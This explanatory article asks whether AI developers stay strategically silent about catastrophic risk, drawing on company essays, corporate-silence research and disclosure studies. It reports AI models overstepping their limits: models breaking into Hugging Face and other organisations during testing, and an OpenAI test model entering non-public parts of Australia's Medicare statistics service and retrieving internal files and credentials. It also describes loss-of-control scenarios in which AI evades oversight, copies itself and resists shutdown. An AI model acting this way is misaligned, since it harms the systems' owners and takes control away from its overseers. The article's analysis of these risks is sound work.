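# Strategic silence by AI developers about catastrophic risk

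## AI developers and the catastrophic risks they talk about

Strategic silence is withholding what one knows or believes about a risk, despite having occasion to speak, because one expects to benefit from saying nothing. Several leaders of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that the technology could end in human extinction, but they seldom explain how that would happen, how likely it is, or what they would do about it. This raises the question of whether their companies are practicing strategic silence.

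### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots. OpenAI, headed by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, whose chief executive is Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to Alphabet, a publicly traded company. Meta, which owns Facebook, is also publicly traded, and Elon Musk's xAI is part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Chinese companies also train powerful models, some of which anyone can download.

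Most of the public talk of catastrophe comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have an unusual legal form. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since a recapitalisation in October 2025, it has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group. OpenAI discussed the recapitalisation plan with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year and made several changes as a result. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Such companies may earn profits for shareholders, but their directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

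OpenAI and Anthropic both grew on private money, but in June 2026 each filed a confidential S-1, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026). An S-1 is the registration document that a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public, and a confidential one goes to the regulator before the public can see it. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) put Anthropic's value that month at almost $1 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus, which named existential risk, followed in October.

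### Three kinds of danger

A catastrophic risk claim is a claim that AI could cause mass death, lasting loss of human control, or damage on a comparable scale. Most of these claims are about misuse, loss of control, or concentration of power.

Misuse means using AI to do great harm, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, describes an extreme case in which criminals create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. Lesser cases have already occurred. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. In September 2026 the company disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

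Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described the usual version, in which a powerful system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Many versions start with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors faster than people can check them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Axios cited, concluded that current systems could not cause loss of control. Smaller failures occurred that summer. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its own had hacked into three other organisations during testing. As the Associated Press noted, people had switched off some of the guardrails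 in these cases, so they are weaker evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

Concentration of power means that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain a hold over everyone else that nobody can undo. OpenAI gives this danger a prominent place. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, argued that a future in which a few institutions control most of the capability cannot be a good one, and they offered wide access to AI as the remedy. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

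People who worry mainly about biological weapons have a reason to restrict who can use the strongest models, while wider access makes more sense to those who worry mainly about concentrated power. If a company calls AI dangerous without naming the danger, its audience cannot tell which policy would help.

### What p(doom) measures

People in the field often express their fears as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios collected some published figures. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99 per cent. Musk has said about 20 per cent, Amodei between 10 and 25, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, between 10 and 20. Yann LeCun, another pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

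These numbers are hard to compare because "doom" has no agreed meaning. Some people mean extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation, or a future in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, and the chance that people survive but permanently lose control at another 15 per cent, could honestly give her p(doom) as either 5 or 20 per cent.

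Estimates can also differ because of the conditions they assume. Many assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks. Our researcher might think that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century and that, if it does, there is a 20 per cent chance of doom following within the century. Her estimate is then 20 per cent if she assumes AGI arrives and 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.2) if she doesn't, provided she sees no danger from weaker systems. Two people can hold the same beliefs and publish numbers that differ by a factor of two or four.

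Hinton himself told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". Amodei (2026) raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. How carefully a company trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's workings, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong all affect the risk. The point is sound, but estimates are still needed, and a useful one must specify the behaviour it assumes. A company could give one figure for the present pace of development and another for a slower pace, so the public could see how much it expects a slowdown to reduce the risk.

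### From the 2023 statement to the Security Council

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all signed, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. The Center kept the statement short and named no cause, probability, date or countermeasure, so that people who disagreed about the details could sign it together.

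Longer texts followed, including Amodei's (2026) *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, which set out to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a plan to address them. He also criticised "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about it. He thought sensational voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he was optimistic that people would overcome the risks, but only if AI leaders and governments were candid with the public. He expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, meaning machines that match the ability of Nobel laureates across many sciences and work without pause.

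In early June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a series of papers in the same fortnight as their S-1 filings. The first, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), appeared on 3 June and proposed a federal framework that would build on existing state laws and strengthen CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the two companies differed over who should set the pace of AI development. OpenAI held that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide it, while Anthropic proposed to help build the means for a pause.

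In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used internal data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development. Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. The length of tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Favaro and Clark drew three possible futures from these trends. In the first, which they thought unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, AI does most of the research while people still choose the direction and judge the results. Favaro and Clark believed Anthropic was probably heading towards this second future. In the third, AI systems build their own successors.

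Favaro and Clark described how people might lose control in that third future. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their makers did not intend. If such models design the next generation, these faults could become more frequent and harder to understand with each round, until people lose control. Favaro and Clark added that developers might be unable to build tools to detect whether this was happening. They also wrote that capable, well-behaved models might instead solve the safety problem themselves. The document explains the mechanism unusually clearly for a company publication, but it gives no probability for either outcome, and its timeline dates the step at which AI builds AI as "20XX?".

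Both companies asked for less in their papers than press accounts at the time suggested. Those accounts said both were calling for a global slowdown, and Nolan reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic wanted to make a slowdown or a temporary pause possible, and expected to take part in one only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It said a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop, a way to check that each had done so, and agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Checking would be difficult because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic acknowledged that it could pause alone at once, but Favaro and Clark thought that would mainly change which company was in front.

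Altman and Pachocki's plan, dated 8 June, also put the slowdown in the future. They wanted an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk, with the power to slow development "when needed". Most of the text concerns benefits, and it begins by comparing AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. Their only dated forecast was that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They did not say when any danger might arise, or describe the catastrophe that the new organisation was meant to prevent.

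Employees of AI laboratories also pressed for a slower pace. In July, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted a slowdown that outsiders could verify and that bound every company to the same rules at the same time.

By September the chief executives, who had earlier asked for the option to slow down in the future, were asking for a slower pace now. Pachocki was the first to call for this. Kahn (2026) reported on 8 September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that he had called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. In a policy paper from the same weeks, OpenAI repeated his phrase "extreme caution" and promised to push for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

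*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) came out on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Amodei listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and wrote that commercial incentives could make them worse. He concluded, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had previously thought that investment in safety could keep up, but the speed of progress since roughly the summer had helped to change his mind. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) led with his warning that swarms of rogue AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could take over the internet in as little as six months. In the Associated Press account, the range was six months to a year, and the forecast held only if companies did not give more time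 to safeguards.

Other company heads agreed within hours. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) named Altman, Musk and Hassabis among those who endorsed a slower pace on social media. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping. "But it should be slower than it otherwise could be," he said. Amodei had written 3,800 words, but the others could agree without writing at that length, and agreeing to a slower pace reveals little about which catastrophe a person fears.

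On 23 September Altman addressed the United Nations Security Council in New York, and Amodei spoke by video. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Altman contrasted a world of concentrated power and opaque decisions with one in which AI works for people. He asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". According to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026), the two also raised biological weapons and the loss of human control. Bengio went further than either on timing, calling the dangers "real and imminent" at the session, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Both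 executives promised to slow down where safety required it, but both companies had released new models since their calls for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier.

Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November, in which he proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, highlighted Amodei's disclosure that the company had delayed a training run.

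In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI talk openly about catastrophe in general, but they rarely present a specific risk scenario together with a plan for meeting it. A specific scenario states a cause and a course of events, and ideally a likelihood and a date. These elements appear separately in different texts. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent covers any catastrophic outcome. Favaro and Clark described a course of events but gave no odds, while Altman and Pachocki gave dates only for the automation of research, not for the danger. The forecast about swarms of agents comes closest, with a cause and a deadline, though press accounts reported it as something that "might" or "could" happen. Why do executives who are willing to tell the Security Council that humanity is at risk so seldom give the cause, odds, date and plan together?

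## What counts as strategic silence

An AI developer's silence about catastrophic risk is strategic only if the company has a belief or evidence about the risk, has an occasion to speak, chooses not to, and expects to benefit from that choice. An executive who never gives the odds of a catastrophe may be withholding an estimate, but she may also have none, or nobody may have asked her for one.

### The four conditions

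A company with no belief or evidence about a risk is ignorant of it and withholds nothing. *When silence is golden* (Le, Teo and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "natural silence" for cases in which circumstances keep an organisation from obtaining or passing on the facts. A company that sincerely thinks a danger is imaginary also withholds nothing by not warning of it. It's harder to judge a company that could find out and prefers not to. If managers cancel a study because they fear the answer, they have no result to hide, but they may be strategically silent about the suspicion that made them cancel it.

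Silence also counts as strategic only if the company had an occasion to speak, since companies hold beliefs about many matters on which nobody expects to hear from them. *Conceptualising Silence in External Corporate Communication* (Yusuf, Yousaf and colleagues, 2023) defined corporate silence as purposely withholding information from people who may expect it, take an interest in it, or suffer from its concealment. Nearly everyone has an interest in whether AI could kill them, so on that definition a developer would have an occasion to speak every day. A narrower test is whether people think it is the company's place to speak. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does corporate silence backfire* described research by Christopher Bruno and Tyler Wry, who found that companies are most likely to draw criticism for staying silent when people both expect them to speak and believe they have a responsibility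 to do so. Bruno and Wry studied polarising political issues rather than dangerous products, but frontier developers would seem to meet both conditions easily, because they make the technology and several of their leaders raised the subject of extinction themselves. A firm that only uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails has much less occasion to speak.

The company must also be free to speak and choose not to. If a court order or secrecy law forbids disclosure, the company hasn't chosen silence. Silence on legal advice can still count, because a company can disregard its lawyers. Le and colleagues listed legal worries among the usual reasons for deliberate silence. Silence is also not a choice if an employee writes a warning but forgets to send it.

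Finally, the company must expect an advantage from its silence. Some companies never publish forecasts of any kind, so they leave out the odds of catastrophe from habit rather than for advantage. Such habits are common. In three of the eight crises that Le and colleagues examined, the organisation had responded to similar trouble with silence before. The advantage can be financial, but a company might also hope to attract less scrutiny or to avoid looking hypocritical for building what it calls dangerous. Its silence still counts as strategic if the advantage never comes, as long as the company expected one when it decided to say nothing.

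Outsiders can usually tell whether a company had an occasion to speak, but they rarely know what it believed or hoped to gain by staying silent unless they have internal documents or testimony. Most accusations of strategic silence are therefore inferences.

### Silence, lies and vague answers

Suppose a developer's safety staff believe there is a 5 per cent chance of losing control of its next model, and a reporter asks the company's spokeswoman how dangerous that model is. If she declines to answer, she is silent. If she says there is no danger, she is denying the risk, and she is also lying if she knows what the safety staff believe. She could instead tell a half-truth by saying that the current model has passed every test for loss of control. That may be accurate, but the reporter will probably conclude that the next model is safe too.

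She might also give a vague acknowledgement, such as saying that powerful AI carries serious risks, or answer by substitution and talk about the company's work against online fraud. In both cases she has still withheld the 5 per cent. It is therefore more useful to ask what a company has withheld than whether it has said anything. The form of withholding also matters legally, since securities law generally treats a misleading half-truth more severely than pure silence.

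Researchers often use "silence" more loosely. Le and colleagues applied it to deliberately scant and ambiguous statements, and Yusuf and colleagues wrote of "empty speech", in which a company talks without conveying any real information. By that standard, the executives who endorsed a slower pace of AI development in September 2026 without naming a danger might count as silent. The four conditions are stricter and would require evidence that those executives held a more specific view and expected to gain by keeping it to themselves.

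### Research on corporate silence

Most research on strategic silence concerns crises such as accidents and product recalls. Public relations scholars have usually told companies to speak early, because silence lets rumours spread and people take it for guilt. Le and colleagues questioned this advice. They chose eight crises from 2012 to 2017 in which an organisation or a leader had evidently kept quiet on purpose. They read English-language news reports and official statements about each, then sorted the silences by the apparent intention behind them.

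Organisations use an avoiding silence when they don't want to deal with certain people or issues. In India, one organisation ignored protesting farmers for 40 days because it did not want to grant the loan waivers they demanded. A hiding silence means withholding information indefinitely. After a steel company's toxic waste polluted the coast of central Vietnam in 2016, the organisation handling the disaster withheld details of the chemicals even from victims and their doctors. A delaying silence gives an organisation time to investigate and prepare a response. When hackers broke into a technology company's website for developers in 2013, the company took the site down, posted a maintenance notice, and explained the breach three days later.

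In all four cases of avoiding or hiding silence, outside pressure forced the organisation to speak, and its image suffered. The four delaying silences ended as planned, and those responsible mostly kept or regained their standing. Even so, silence made matters worse in six of the eight crises, including two with delaying silences.

Le and colleagues studied only eight cases and inferred intentions partly from how each silence ended. For example, they concluded that Myanmar's leader had been preparing a response during three weeks of silence about the violence in Rakhine State, because the speech that followed invited foreign observers. If a silence counts as delaying because a well-prepared statement followed it, delaying silences will naturally tend to end well. The sample also includes only silences that ended and reached the newspapers, so a company thinking of hiding something can't use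 it to estimate how likely it is that nobody will ever find out.

Pang, Jin and colleagues (2022) followed up with an online experiment in *Breaking the sound of silence*. In 2019, they told a nationally representative sample of Americans about a fictitious company that had kept quiet during a crisis. Everyone read about the same crisis, but in one version the company was forced to speak, and in the other it spoke when it had planned to. The way the silence ended affected how much risk to society people perceived, which in turn affected how willing they were to share information about the crisis. The effect depended on how well they thought of the company.

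Augustine Pang explained the findings more plainly in *To speak or not to speak* (SMU City Perspectives, 2024). A company's reputation suffers when a leak or news report forces it to speak, whereas a company that speaks on its own schedule can frame the story. How the silence ended did not directly change how risky people thought the situation was. If a company needs time, Pang advised, it should explain why it is silent and when it will speak, and it should not hide information from those affected.

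The experiment compared two ways of ending a silence, so it is not evidence that silence is better than speaking at once. Its result is also hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Crash investigators can promise to speak once they have analysed the black box, but a company that withholds its estimate of the risk of human extinction has no such event to wait for. It would have to set its own deadline, perhaps by promising to publish an estimate with each new model.

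Yusuf and colleagues were more interested in motives. They interviewed 26 people in Pakistan who prepare, audit or regulate company reports, and derived five forms of silence from their answers:

- Defensive silence protects the company from trouble.
- Prosocial silence helps other companies in its group or industry, or wins their approval.
- Opportunistic silence serves the managers' own interests.
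- Authoritative silence comes from the arrogance or indifference of a powerful company.
- Counteractive silence is a protest against those in authority.

Defensive silence is the kind most relevant to AI. The finance chief of one listed Pakistani company said that about 71 organisations, from tax offices to the local police, put pressure on industrialists, and that any disclosure would bring officials asking for bribes. Managers like him kept quiet although they had done nothing wrong, so a company's fear of its regulators is weak evidence that it has something shameful to hide. Authoritative silence may not be strategic at all, since a company that can't be bothered to answer expects no benefit from staying silent. Yusuf and colleagues warned that motives often mix and that their importance varies with the setting. Pakistan's listed companies, many of which belong to politically connected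 families, have little in common with AI laboratories in San Francisco.

However, companies do not fully control what their silence means. Executives who want to stay out of a controversy intend their silence to seem neutral, as *When Corporate Silence Is Costly* (2024) noted, but a polarised public may not take it that way. López de Pedro (2026) went further in *Your Silence Speaks Loudly*, arguing that silence can commit a company to a position, much as a promise would. This happens when other people reinterpret the silence and attribute a view to the company, whatever it intended. López de Pedro's example is Disney's silence about HB 1557, a Florida law that restricted teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in schools.

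Something similar could happen to AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, and observers may conclude that Meta dismisses the danger. Meta could then end up defending a view it never stated. But this would not make Zuckerberg's silence strategic, because that depends on what he believed and expected, not on how others interpreted it.

### Withholding dangerous details

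A company sometimes stays silent to protect the public. Such silence is deliberate, but it is not strategic in the sense used here. For example, a developer that discovers its model can guide a novice through making a deadly virus should not publish the steps. Almost no reader could put them to good use, while one malicious reader might kill millions, and the company could never take them back. Even a partial account could help an attacker by showing which of several methods works. The developer can privately give the details to the vaccine makers and government biologists who need them.

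This argument applies to a weapon recipe but not to a probability. Suppose the same developer believes there is a 3 per cent chance that someone will use AI to start a pandemic within five years. That figure would not show a terrorist how to do it, but it would help a legislator decide whether to pay for vaccine stockpiles or require safety tests before a model's release. Dates are equally harmless in this respect, and so are most causes when described in general terms. Favaro and Clark explained how people might lose control of AI without giving anyone the means to bring it about.

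Fear of causing panic is a poor excuse for AI developers in particular to withhold figures, since Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly given double-digit odds of catastrophe without causing a panic. Le and colleagues considered the same concern in the case of a 2015 hepatitis C outbreak in Singapore, which affected 25 hospital patients and which investigators linked to seven deaths. The organisation responsible waited four months before announcing what it thought had caused the infections. Le and colleagues thought its caution might be justified, because a premature warning could have set off a panic. But that organisation was waiting for the results of an investigation, and it still faced public criticism for the delay.

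A better objection is that a date for the arrival of dangerous AI could spur rival companies and governments to hurry. But developers don't seem to worry about this when they describe progress. Altman and Pachocki, for instance, gave a date for the automation of OpenAI's research.

### Three difficult cases

Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that AI "could go very wrong" and says no more. She has vaguely acknowledged a danger, but whether she is also being strategically silent depends on what she left out and why. If she has a particular disaster in mind and changes the subject when asked how likely it is, she has a belief about the risk and an opportunity to state it, and she chooses not to. She may also benefit, because she appears candid without making a claim that anyone could hold her to. If she has only a general unease, or the interview ran out of time, her silence isn't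 strategic. One such remark is therefore weak evidence of strategic silence, and repeated refusals to answer the same question over several years are much stronger evidence.

A firm can publish a 200-page safety report and still be strategically silent about catastrophic risk. Yusuf and colleagues stressed that one cannot understand a company's silence by measuring how much it discloses, because the same company may report at length on some matters and keep quiet about others. Suppose the report, which is an occasion to give an estimate of catastrophic risk, contains none. If the safety team had written down a probability and an executive cut it to avoid bad headlines, the firm is strategically silent about the probability, however frank it is about everything else. If nobody ever made an estimate, the firm has no number to withhold. It may also have an estimate that it considers too unreliable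 to publish, which is a respectable position given that Geoffrey Hinton called such figures gut feelings. But it can still inform readers by saying that it has an estimate and explaining why it does not trust it.

A firm can inform a regulator while staying silent towards the public. Le and colleagues mentioned an earlier typology that included this practice, in which an organisation moves information to a less visible forum. A private report is the right way to disclose the details of a weapon. Privately reporting the probability of a catastrophe is better than nothing, since the regulator can act on it, but voters cannot judge whether the regulator has done enough about a danger they have never heard of. The firm has no choice if the law requires confidentiality, but its silence towards the public is strategic if it asked for confidentiality to avoid alarming its customers.

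### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

The clearest recent case of a developer temporarily keeping quiet concerned an event rather than a prediction. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had difficulty getting the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

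This happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after the company began to review its past training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

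The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI did not know about the breach until August because nobody had examined its records of it. It knew by 12 August and waited another 29 days.

OpenAI certainly had an occasion to speak during those days, because Services Australia could not fix the flaw in its system without knowing about it. Keeping the flaw from the public until it was fixed would have been sensible, for the same reason that one doesn't publish a weapon recipe, but that was no reason to keep it from the agency. There may have been another occasion. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the matter. That counts against Altman only if he already knew about the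 breach when they met.

OpenAI has accepted that it chose to wait. It apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted those affected, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Le and colleagues would call this a delaying silence.

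It is less clear whether OpenAI expected to gain from the delay. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, so OpenAI disclosed a breach it could have hidden. But the extra weeks did not produce an accurate account. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the company's later statement, as Gibson reported it, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Orr works for a competitor and had an interest in the comparison, but his answer suggests that a month was not the only reasonable period. On the public evidence, OpenAI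 knowingly delayed when it should have spoken, but nobody has shown that it did so for advantage.

Outsiders could work all this out because a breach has a date, a victim and a trail of records. A company's belief about a future catastrophe usually has none of these, so the company can stay silent for years and no one can say when the silence began. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. If the company applied that lesson to catastrophic risk, it would publish its rough estimates now, because no one will have more than partial information before the event.

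## What developers say and leave out

Large companies that build general-purpose AI often write about biased algorithms and rarely about losing control of their systems. Two large studies of corporate documents from late 2026 show this pattern, but neither covers OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies that talk most about catastrophe.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues examined 539 public documents from 200 companies. They took the 100 listed companies with the highest market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. For each, they collected the annual report and any other official document they could find about AI risks or AI governance.

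A program searched these documents for 165 terms and extracted 7,085 passages. A language model then judged whether each passage acknowledged any of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 74 earlier lists. Human reviewers checked the result for every company and every risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

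Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimated that the same was true of 62 per cent of the largest 1,000. Forty-one of the top 100 acknowledged risks from discrimination, 35 from weapons and cyberattacks, and 29 from fraud. Only four mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself. Two mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. None acknowledged that AI could concentrate power, or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety.

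These totals are a poor guide to AI developers, because most companies in the sample, such as Nestlé, do not develop general-purpose AI and have little reason to warn about rogue AI. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, which include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, 11 (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination and two (15 per cent) acknowledged misalignment. The gap is wide, but with so few companies, one more acknowledgement of misalignment would have raised the second figure to 23 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek were not in the sample because their shares did not trade publicly.

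Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards, the technical documents that developers publish about individual models, and any interview or speech that a company had not published as its official position. The 15 per cent figure therefore applies only to corporate documents, and developers often discuss misalignment in the excluded sources. The researchers finished their searches in February 2026, before the warnings of that September.

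Saeri and colleagues compared the risks companies acknowledged with a companion survey in which 272 experts rated the same risks over three rounds. The experts expected the worst harms between 2025 and 2030 to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Companies acknowledged the more severe risks no more often than the milder ones (rank correlation −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero). Weapons and cyberattacks were an exception, since they were both severe and widely acknowledged. But that category includes everything from AI-written malware to nuclear weapons, and a company that warned only of malware was counted as acknowledging it.

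The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new measures. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, a level of damage that a bad hurricane can cause, so these are not estimates of extinction.

Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when their own sector was vulnerable to it, but not when experts held them especially responsible for dealing with it. Each extra point on a five-point scale of vulnerability went with a 7.4-percentage-point rise in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Saeri and colleagues thought their results fitted earlier findings that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those whose harms fall on the public.

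### Incidents and securities filings

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on harms that had already happened. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must warn investors about material risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers gathered 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after the event.

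To match incidents to filings, the researchers used a language model to assign each incident, and each warning about AI in the filings, to one of the 24 risk types in the MIT repository. They then checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet had warned investors about the first type of harm and continued to do so afterwards, but it did not warn about the second type before or after the incident.

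Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk beforehand in 852 cases, or 45 per cent. In another 99 they disclosed it only afterwards, and in the remaining 950, half of the total, they disclosed it neither before nor after.

Companies had warned in advance of 62 per cent of system failures, such as malfunctions, false output and security breaches, but only 1 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentrated power. They had warned of none of the 65 incidents that damaged the wider supply of information, and only two of the 40 that involved concentration of power.

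Companies also differed in how often they had warned of the relevant risk before an incident. Tesla had done so for 93 per cent of its incidents, mainly because its filings already described crashes involving its driver-assistance features. The figure was 44 per cent for Alphabet and 41 per cent for Meta. Amazon had a relevant warning in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents.

Disclosure has grown quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type companies never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. However, companies do not seem to have learned from their own accidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, 94 per cent were in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6 per cent followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Companies also seldom became more specific after an incident.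 Only 23 of the 1,901 led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved.

Many of the warnings that counted as disclosure were vague. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models reread 94 of the matches. One classified the warning as describing the harm in 89 matches, but only in general terms in 43 of these. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as advance disclosure of its Bing chatbot making things up. If the researchers had required more specific warnings, they would have found even less disclosure.

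Allmendinger and colleagues inferred that companies disclose harms in their filings when those harms threaten to cost them money. The victim of a car crash can sue, but damage to a country's press rarely gives any one person a legal claim. The inference is plausible, but the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. It is also unclear how far the finding extends to catastrophic risk. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and human extinction would ruin shareholders too, so a company could hardly omit it on the ground that only the public would suffer.

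The data again leave out private companies, including OpenAI. Allmendinger and colleagues found more incidents linked to OpenAI than to any company in their sample except Alphabet.

### What company leaders say about extreme risk

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the private developers too. Twice a year the institute, an American nonprofit, collects evidence on how AI companies handle safety, and a panel of outside experts grades them. One of the index's 37 indicators concerns how often, how specifically and how prominently companies and their leaders talk about catastrophic harm. The summer 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, so it predates both companies' September calls for a slower pace.

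The institute campaigns on these risks. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. David Krueger, one of the seven graders, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. The institute therefore has an interest in showing that companies say too little, although it publishes the quotations it relies on. It also applied its rules loosely. The indicator excludes formal safety frameworks, which set out how developers will handle dangerous models, yet the institute cited Meta's framework as a sign of improvement.

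The institute considers Anthropic's leaders to have been among the most consistent communicators of extreme risk. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. He gave a cause and a date, so people can compare his forecast with what had happened by mid-2026, when that period ended. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked research that might have led to such weapons. This suggests that people were trying to make them, but not that AI would have let them succeed.

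Anthropic's main change since 2025 has been to its promises. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs when it should hold back a dangerous model. The company replaced binding commitments, including one to consider pausing, with recommendations to the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic's warnings had become sharper and its commitments weaker.

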